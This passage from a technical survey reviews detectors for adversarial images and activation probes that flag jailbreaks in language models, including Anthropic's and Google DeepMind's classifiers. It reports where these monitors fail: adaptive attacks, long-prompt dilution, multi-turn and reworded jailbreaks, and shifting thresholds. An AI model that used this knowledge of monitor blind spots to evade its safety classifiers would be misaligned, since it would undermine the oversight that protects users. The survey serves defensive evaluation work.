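A second detector combines a noise test with a count of the steps an attack needs to change the image's label. Its designers built an adaptive attack meant to satisfy four conditions at once. A simpler attack reduced the classifier's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0%, and the detector caught none of the images.

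A third defence trains a separate detector for each class against adversarial images. Tramèr and colleagues initially expected it to withstand their attacks. At a false positive rate of 5%, they reduced its robust accuracy from 30% to 11% in one version and from 55% to 37% in another. They doubt that a better attack would lower these figures much further, so the defence offers some protection. But even 37% is less than an ordinary adversarially trained classifier achieves without a detector.

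Tramèr and colleagues conclude that no automated tool can test every defence. They point out that for any attack, someone can build a weak defence that blocks it. Resisting an adaptive attack designed for an earlier detector is therefore little evidence that a new detector is robust.

*Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues, 2021) identifies a common reason adaptive tests fail. Most of these tests add the classifier's loss to the detector's score with a fixed weight. The search can then use up the allowed perturbation making an image look much cleaner to the detector than it needs to, while the classifier still labels it correctly. The paper's two attacks avoid this by working on whichever condition the image does not yet meet.

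They tested four detectors. The first, the honeypot defence, trains the classifier to react to hidden patterns, so that attacks tend to reproduce those patterns and their recognisable activations. The second is dense-layer analysis (DLA), the alarm model of Sperl and colleagues, and the third is the sensitivity inconsistency detector (SID). The fourth uses statistics of neighbouring pixels, an approach borrowed from methods for finding messages hidden in images.

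The table gives the percentage of targeted attacks that fooled the classifier and escaped detection. Where Bryniarski and colleagues ran both attacks, it shows the result of the more successful one. The false positive rate is 5% except in the last column, where it is 50%.

| Detector | Original result | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.031 | ε = 0.031, 50% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypot | 2 | 100 | 100 | 92 |
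| DLA | at most 13 | 83 | 100 | 87 |
| SID | at most 9 | 93 | 100 | 98 |
| Pixel statistics | 3 | 99 | 100 | 62 |

With ε = 0.031, or about 8 grey levels, every attack succeeded when the detectors were set to a false positive rate of 5%. Most attacks still succeeded when the threshold was strict enough to flag half of all clean images. The result for pixel statistics is weaker evidence about the original detector, because Bryniarski and colleagues rebuilt it with simpler features and a small neural network.

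The DLA result also shows that the original evaluation overstated how large a perturbation an attacker needs. The adaptive attack of Sperl and colleagues needed an average L2 distance of 5.06 on CIFAR-10. A better search succeeded with perturbations of at most 8 grey levels, which have an L2 distance of at most 1.74, about a third as large.

Neither of the two new attacks was always better. At ε = 0.01, the first got past DLA 83% of the time and the second 37%. Against the honeypot defence, at a false positive rate of 50%, the second succeeded 93% of the time and the first about 50%. The worst-case success rate against a defence could therefore be much higher than the rate measured with one attack.

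### Turning a robust detector into a robust classifier

These failures do not prove that the next detector will fail. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) gives a more general argument that applies whatever the detector takes as input.

Consider a system that either labels an image or rejects it. For a clean image x with correct label y, the system is robust at distance ε if:

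- it accepts x and labels it y
- for every image within ε of x, it either outputs y or rejects the image

The first condition rules out a system that simply rejects everything.

Tramèr uses this system to build a classifier that never rejects and is robust at distance ε/2. Suppose the classifier receives x̂, which an attacker has moved by at most ε/2 from x. It works as follows:

1. If the system accepts x̂, output the system's label.
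2. If it rejects x̂, search within ε/2 of x̂ for an image x′ that it accepts, and output the label of x′.
3. If there is no such image, output a random label.

The label in step 1 is correct because x̂ is within ε of x, where the system never accepts an image with a wrong label. If the classifier reaches step 2, the search must succeed, because x itself is within ε/2 of x̂ and the system accepts it. The search may find some other image x′ first, but by the triangle inequality,

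d(x, x′) ≤ d(x, x̂) + d(x̂, x′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε

So x′ is also within ε of x, and its label must be correct. The classifier therefore correctly labels every attack within ε/2 on every image where the original system was robust at ε. For example, if the original system withstands changes of 8 grey levels on 90% of images, the classifier withstands changes of 4 grey levels on at least 90%.

Error-correcting codes work the same way. Suppose a sender transmits each bit three times, as 000 or 111. The receiver can detect one or two flipped bits, because it takes three flips to turn one valid message into the other. But choosing the nearest valid message corrects only one flipped bit. If 000 arrives as 110, the receiver will wrongly choose 111. Clean images correspond to valid messages, and the perturbation corresponds to the flipped bits.

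The search in step 2 makes the classifier impractical. For a CIFAR-10 image, changing each of the 3,072 values by up to 4 grey levels in either direction gives 9³⁰⁷², or about 10²⁹³¹, candidates. Gradient descent might find an accepted image much faster, but it could get stuck because a deep network's output is not a convex function of the pixels.

Tramèr argues that this classifier, though impractical, is relevant to real ones because it needs no more training data than the detector, and current robust classifiers seem to be limited by data more than by computing power. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training can produce a classifier that gets every attacked training image right but many attacked test images wrong. No one has shown how to fix this with a longer search at test time. Tramèr accepts that it might be possible, so his argument casts doubt on strong detection results without refuting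 them.

Conversely, a classifier that is robust at ε/2 can be turned into a detector that is robust at ε by rejecting any image that has a differently labelled image within ε/2 of it. If this system accepted an attacked image x̂ within ε of x and gave it a wrong label, every image within ε/2 of x̂ would have the same wrong label, including the midpoint between x and x̂. This cannot happen, because the midpoint is also within ε/2 of x, where the classifier is always right. The resulting detector is also impractical, and it rejects clean images on which the classifier was not robust.

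Leaving aside computing time, letting a defence reject images can at most double the perturbation size it withstands at a given robust accuracy. This limit also applies to detectors that use hidden-layer activations.

### What the reduction implies for published detectors

Tramèr used the argument to check 14 published detectors. Where a paper did not report robust accuracy directly, he estimated a minimum by subtracting three figures from 100%: the classifier's error on clean images, the detector's false positive rate and the share of attacks it missed. For one CIFAR-10 detector, tested with L2 perturbations of up to 4, these were 5%, 20% and 19%. Its robust accuracy would therefore be at least 56%. This implies that a classifier could reach the same robust accuracy against perturbations of up to 2, but the best one Tramèr knew of reached 10%.

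The table gives the results for six detectors. The implied accuracies are minimums, in per cent.

| Detector | Dataset and ε | Implied accuracy at ε/2 | Best classifier at ε/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LID | MNIST, L2, 4.2 | 99 | 72 |
| Density and uncertainty | CIFAR-10, L2, 2.7 | 43 | 36 |
| Mahalanobis | CIFAR-10, L∞, 20/255 | 81 | 59 |
| NIC | CIFAR-10, L∞, 4/255 | 96 | 85 |
| *The Odds are Odd* | CIFAR-10, L∞, 8/255 | 66 | 79 |
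| Hendrycks and Gimpel | ImageNet, L∞, 10/255 | 76 | 30 |

The results reported for 12 of the 14 detectors implied that a classifier could be more robust than any known at the time, but none of the papers claimed such a breakthrough. Tramèr attributes most of these results to weak tests. Most of the papers used fixed attacks that ignored the detector, but he treated their results as estimates of worst-case performance.

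That is a fair criticism of a paper that claims general robustness. But if a paper claims only to detect attacks made without knowledge of the detector, it has not made the claim in the table, and its results may be correct.

Passing the check is not evidence that a detector works. *The Odds are Odd* was one of the two detectors that passed, even though Tramèr and colleagues had already reduced its detection rate to 0%.

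Results for certified defences, which come with a mathematical proof of robustness, closely match the argument. On CIFAR-10, the best certified classifier Tramèr considered had a robust accuracy of 39% at a distance of 4/255, and a certified detector reached 37% at 8/255. When those distances were doubled, the classifier had 33% at 8/255 and the detector had 32% at 16/255. The detector withstood perturbations about twice as large at nearly the same accuracy, without needing an impractical search.

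The argument requires a distance measure that obeys the triangle inequality. The usual measure for adversarial patches, the number of adjacent pixels the attacker changes, does not obey it, so the limit might not apply to patches.

### What a detector can still add

Many detectors still work well against attackers who do not know about them, but their value then depends on keeping them secret. Hiding only a detector's parameters is probably not enough, since attackers in Carlini and Wagner's test succeeded 98% of the time using a copy they had trained themselves.

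Detectors can also force attackers to make larger changes to an image. On MNIST, kernel density forced changes that people could begin to notice. On CIFAR-10, the changes stayed invisible even when dropout made them five times as large, so the benefit depends on how small the changes were to begin with.

A detector that misses most attacks can still expose an attacker who has to make repeated attempts. If it misses 57% of successful attacks and the results are independent, ten such attacks will all escape detection only 0.4% of the time. This does not help against an attacker with a copy of the detector, who can test images privately and submit only one that passes.

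Another defense is to train the detector against adaptive attacks, as Metzen and colleagues did. *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure* (2024) describes this as a game in which the attacker changes the image to raise the detector's loss and the defender changes the detector's weights to lower it. In the most detailed recent test, Vashagh and Razavi-Far's verifier accepted 57% of successful adaptive attacks on CIFAR-10.

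They also attacked several simpler detectors directly. On CIFAR-10, a version of the Mahalanobis score that ignores correlations between activations had an AUROC of 0.6% and missed every attack. Detectors based on hidden layers did no better there than the classifier's own confidence, which had an AUROC of 3%. On SVHN and STL-10, some hidden-layer scores had higher AUROCs than confidence, but they all missed at least 97% of attacks.

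The verifier's result is plausible by Tramèr's check. Its classifier misclassifies about 7% of clean CIFAR-10 images, while the verifier flags about 6% of clean images and misses 57% of attacks. That gives a robust accuracy of roughly 30% at 8/255. The implied classifier would have the same accuracy at 4/255, where adversarial training had reached 79% by 2021. The verifier is therefore also well below the limit, so the limit does not rule out better detectors.

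On CIFAR-10, the adaptive L2 attack nearly always bypassed the verifier, even though its AUROC was 65%. With a threshold set to flag about 5% of clean images, the verifier flagged only 2.7% of attacked ones.

Other recent papers include adaptive tests. Vashagh and Razavi-Far used them for GraphRectify, and *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (2026) combines them with tests on attacks the detector was not trained on.

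*USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tests images in a batch rather than one at a time. It compares the batch's activations in the classifier's second-to-last layer with those of a clean reference set. To set the threshold, it repeatedly shuffles the two sets together, divides them again and recomputes the difference. If only 5% of the shuffled differences exceed the threshold, about 5% of clean batches should trigger a false alarm.

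Carlini and Wagner found that an earlier test of this kind, which compared the images themselves, was useless on CIFAR-10 even with 10,000 images. A similar test on activations, which Zhou and colleagues use as a baseline, detected 91% of batches of 100 adversarial images but only 59% of batches of 20. Their own method also compares how widely the activations spread and how they respond to random noise. It detected nearly every batch of 10 images at ε = 4/255.

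Tramèr's argument does not directly limit such a test, because the test does not decide whether to accept each image. But an alarm does not identify the attacked images, and a harmless change in the incoming images can also trigger it. An attacker could try to hide a few adversarial images among many clean ones. Zhou and colleagues tested batches in which as few as 20% of the images were adversarial, and they report that the method also withstands an adaptive attack they designed. Independent attackers need to confirm that result, because many earlier defences passed their designers' adaptive tests and later failed.

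## Activation-based attack detectors in language models

Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, and a jailbreak is a prompt written to get an answer anyway. Jailbreak detectors work in basically the same way as Metzen and colleagues' image detector, with a small classifier, usually called a probe, that takes the frozen model's activations as input. The simplest probes are linear, like the logistic regressions used on images, and others use a small neural network.

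A linear probe can work because harmfulness is easy to read from the activations of plainly worded requests. Yu, Do and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*, found that the hidden states of harmful and harmless prompts differ along one direction, and that known attacks shift those of harmful prompts towards those of harmless ones. A probe trained only on plainly worded requests could therefore miss disguised ones.

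### What changes when the input is text

Image attacks usually have to stay within a distance ε of the original image, but a jailbreak attacker can rewrite the whole prompt or spread a request over several turns. Without an ε, there is no standard attack strength at which to compare detectors. Tramèr's argument, which turns a detector robust at ε into a classifier robust at ε/2, also depends on this limit, so it does not apply to jailbreaks.

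The clean version of a jailbreak is also undefined. An attacked photograph of a stop sign has an original that shows the same sign, but the plain request behind a jailbreak is itself harmful, and some jailbreaks never had a plainer version. Training on pairs of attacked and clean inputs would therefore have no obvious target, which makes reconstruction harder than detection to adapt from images to language models.

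Most image detectors are trained on labels for whether someone altered the input, while language-model probes are trained on labels for whether a prompt is harmful or an attack. A probe should flag a harmful request in plain words and pass a strange but harmless one, so measuring how far a prompt's activations are from ordinary ones is not enough to classify it. The harmless prompts that are hardest to classify are about the same subjects as the attacks, such as a student's question about a past data breach.

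### One score from many tokens

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each layer produces an activation vector for every token. A detector has to combine these vectors into one score.

Averaging fails on long prompts. Suppose 20 harmful tokens score +5 each, all others score −1, and the threshold is 0:

100 tokens: (20 × 5 − 80) / 100 = 0.2
1,000 tokens: (20 × 5 − 980) / 1,000 = −0.88

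The probe flags the short prompt but misses the long one. Taking the highest token score avoids this miss, but each extra token adds a chance of a false alarm. If each harmless token had an independent one-in-a-million chance of crossing the threshold, the probe would flag 0.1% of harmless prompts with 1,000 tokens and 59% of those with 900,000.

Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, tried a compromise at the AI company Anthropic. They update a moving average after each token and keep its highest value:

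mₜ = 0.5sₜ + 0.5mₜ₋₁

One token with a score of 1 among zeros raises the moving average only to 0.5, while three in a row raise it to 0.875. The probes were trained on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them seeking information about biological weapons. With plain averaging, the probe did worse than the smallest separate text classifier tested, which used 0.6% as much compute as the main model. With the moving average, it performed better than a classifier using 2% and worse than one using 9%, while using an illustrative 0.1% itself. None of the attacks in the test targeted the probes.

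### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to recognise when someone asks Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google language model, for help with cyberattacks. Their findings informed the probes that Google has since deployed in user-facing versions of Gemini.

The probes use activations from a layer halfway through the model. The training set had 3,175 examples, nearly all of them short, and only 41 were attacks spread over several turns. Kramár and colleagues set each threshold on separate validation data, weighting a false alarm on an ordinary prompt ten times as heavily as a missed attack.

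They compared several ways of pooling. An attention probe takes a weighted average over the whole prompt, with weights that depend on the activations. Their selected probe takes such averages within windows of ten tokens and keeps the highest. The table also includes Gemini 2.5 Flash itself, instructed to classify the text. The first two columns give the percentage of ordinary prompts each method flagged, and the others give the percentage of attacks it missed.

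| Method | Flagged, short | Flagged, long | Missed, short | Missed, long | Missed, multi-turn | Missed, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average | 1.1 | 0.5 | 14 | 99 | 63 | 48 |
| Linear, moving average | 1.0 | 13.6 | 11 | 2 | 5 | 14 |
| Attention | 0.3 | 0.0 | 10 | 88 | 36 | 43 |
| Selected probe | 0.7 | 1.2 | 9 | 3 | 26 | 42 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3 | 0.7 | 9 | 6 | 14 | 21 |

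The long harmless prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens and were mostly computer code. At that length, the linear and attention probes that average over the whole prompt missed nearly every attack, although they had caught most short ones. The results suggest that averaging diluted the harmful part. Kramár and colleagues say at one point that attention causes too many false alarms on long prompts, but the attention probe flagged none of the long harmless prompts.

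The moving average solved that problem but raised many false alarms. It flagged 13.6% of ordinary long prompts and 75% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security. The selected probe handled long prompts much better, though it was not trained on any. Training an attention probe on long prompts cut its miss rate on them to 1.3%, but required 22 times the training resources.

Errors caused by a change of attack style were harder to fix. The selected probe still missed 26% of multi-turn attacks and 42% of attacks that another model had reworded as part of a story. The training set contained few multi-turn attacks, so more varied training data might help.

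Running the probe takes less than a ten-thousandth of the compute needed to classify the prompt with a language model, because the activations already exist. A combined system can use the probe alone when its score is very high or very low and send the remaining prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Sending 8% of prompts gave a lower error than either method alone, though the error bars are wide. Attackers who target probes have also evaded them, and Kramár and colleagues say their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

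### Anthropic's probe for Claude

Anthropic trains its constitutional classifiers on synthetic examples generated from written rules about permitted and forbidden content. The newest version, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), uses a linear probe on the activations of every layer of Claude, Anthropic's language model. The probe scores both the prompt and the response, and updates its score as Claude writes.

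Each training exchange has a single label, although a harmful exchange may begin harmlessly. Ordinary training would teach the probe to be suspicious of the beginning too. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues therefore average the probe's logits over 16 tokens, giving z̄ₜ, and weight the loss at each position by

wₜ = exp(z̄ₜ) / Σₛ exp(z̄ₛ)

Suppose a harmful exchange has 90 positions with a logit of −4 and 10 with a logit of +4. The 90 harmless-looking positions would get 90% of the weight if all positions counted equally, but they get only 0.3% here. In a harmless exchange, a single position at +4 among 99 at −4 gets 97% of the weight, so training strongly discourages isolated false alarms.

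One test of a probe on Claude Sonnet 4 used about 7,000 exchanges from people hired to find jailbreaks, with the threshold set to flag 0.1% of a public collection of chats. About 1.4% of the attacks succeeded, close to the result for a text classifier built from a small language model, which uses much more compute, but the probe flagged more harmless science questions. Exchanges were cut off at 20,000 tokens, so the test does not show whether the probe would work on prompts as long as Google DeepMind's.

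In the full system, exchanges with a high probe score go to a text classifier, and the final score combines the probe and classifier scores. The table compares this system with three earlier ones. Compute is relative to the oldest system, and a jailbreak is serious if it obtained detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

| System | Compute | Serious jailbreaks | Attempts | Real traffic refused |
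|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and response classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small text classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a text classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The saving in compute is the clearest result. The probe sent only about 5.5% of traffic to the text classifier during a month-long trial on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* estimates that the system would require roughly 1% extra compute if applied to Claude Opus 4.0.

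The evidence for better protection is weaker. At the oldest system's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 serious jailbreaks on average, but would produce one or none about 12% of the time. At the rate of the system with two text classifiers, they would produce one or none nearly half the time. Anthropic had also changed some of the questions and rewards between the tests.

Anthropic describes the new system's refusal rate as an 87% drop from the 0.38% it had published for its first system. In the paper's comparison, however, the oldest system refused only 0.073% of traffic, and two systems without a probe refused less than the new one. These figures are shares of all traffic, not of prompts known to be harmless, but they are close to false positive rates if attacks are rare.

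Anthropic argues that a model's internal representations are much harder to manipulate than its output. This may not hold in general, because Sabour and colleagues' attack on image classifiers made deep activations match those of an unrelated photograph. The people hired to find jailbreaks tested the whole system, so their results do not show how much resistance came from the probe. As in Li and Li's chain, if the first stage judges an attack harmless, the second stage never examines it.

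### Unfamiliar attacks and fixed thresholds

Probes can learn to recognise the dataset a prompt came from instead of the attack. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) collected 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets, several of which contained only attacks or only harmless prompts. A probe on Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model from Meta, had an AUROC of 99.6% when the training and test prompts came from the same datasets. The AUROC fell to 91.2% when Fomin trained the probe on all but one of the datasets and tested it on the one left out.

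A separate classifier identified a prompt's dataset from the activations 96.6% of the time, so the shortcut was available. A gap of 12.5 points remained across five datasets that contained both kinds of prompt, so single-class datasets were not the only cause. Reweighting the examples and removing the directions that identified datasets did not eliminate the gap.

David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, appended an instruction to classify the prompt and read the activations at the end of the instruction. This raised the average AUROC by up to about 4 points on datasets left out of training. Asking the model to choose between "A" and "B", with no explanation of either, worked about as well as asking whether the input was malicious. Asking for a classification apparently makes the activations easier to separate, even when the instruction does not mention attacks.

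A detector with a high AUROC can still perform poorly at the threshold chosen for raising alarms. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, tested a probe on language-model agents, which carry out tasks with software tools. Its AUROC was 92.2%, but at a threshold chosen for a 5% false alarm rate it caught none of the 38 positive cases. Thresholds chosen for a 10% false alarm rate gave 19% to 20%. Gao treats the result on the 38 cases as insufficiently supported because the study had set a minimum of 40 in advance, but missing all 38 is hard to dismiss.

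Updating the language model can also invalidate a detector's threshold. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) reports that ordinary updates changed the false positive rate of an unchanged probe while its AUROC stayed nearly the same. Setting a new threshold on harmless prompts restored the intended rate. This problem is milder than the one caused by replacing an image classifier with a different network, because the probe's scores still rank prompts in much the same order after the update.

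### HiddenDetect

Vision-language models accept images as well as text, which gives attackers a second way in. Jiang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *HiddenDetect*, look for signs in the hidden states that the model is about to refuse. They list words typical of refusals, such as "sorry" and "illegal", and build a vector r with a 1 for each listed word and a 0 for every other word in the model's vocabulary. At layer l, they take the activations hₗ of the prompt's last token and compute

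Fₗ = cos(Uhₗ, r)

The model uses the matrix U to turn its final activations into a score for every possible next word. A high Fₗ means the activations already favour words of refusal. The detector uses six harmful and six harmless examples to choose layers, then combines Fₗ across those layers. It involves no other training. On one set of image attacks, using only the chosen layers raised the AUROC from 64% to 83%.

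The average AUROC over four test sets was 92% for LLaVA, 90% for CogVLM and 83% for Qwen-VL, each more than 10 points above the best competing detector. The highest individual result, 99.7%, may partly reflect the choice of data. The harmful examples in that test set came from a collection of attacks and the harmless ones from a general test of visual skills, so the two groups differed in more than harmfulness. The same model's AUROC was 87% on XSTest, a text-only set from a single source that tests for needless refusals. Jiang and colleagues do not report detection rates at a fixed false positive rate.

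In experiments, the refusal signal was weaker and peaked in later layers for jailbreaks than for direct harmful requests, especially when the jailbreak included a generated image. HiddenDetect therefore depends on a signal that successful attacks tend to suppress.

Most of these image attacks place harmful text or pictures in the image rather than making tiny changes to a photograph. Detection results can vary widely with the type of attack. *Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) tested an adapted version of GradSafe, the strongest competitor in HiddenDetect's main comparison, against five attacks on LLaVA. The adapted version's AUROC was 100% on one attack and 6% on another.
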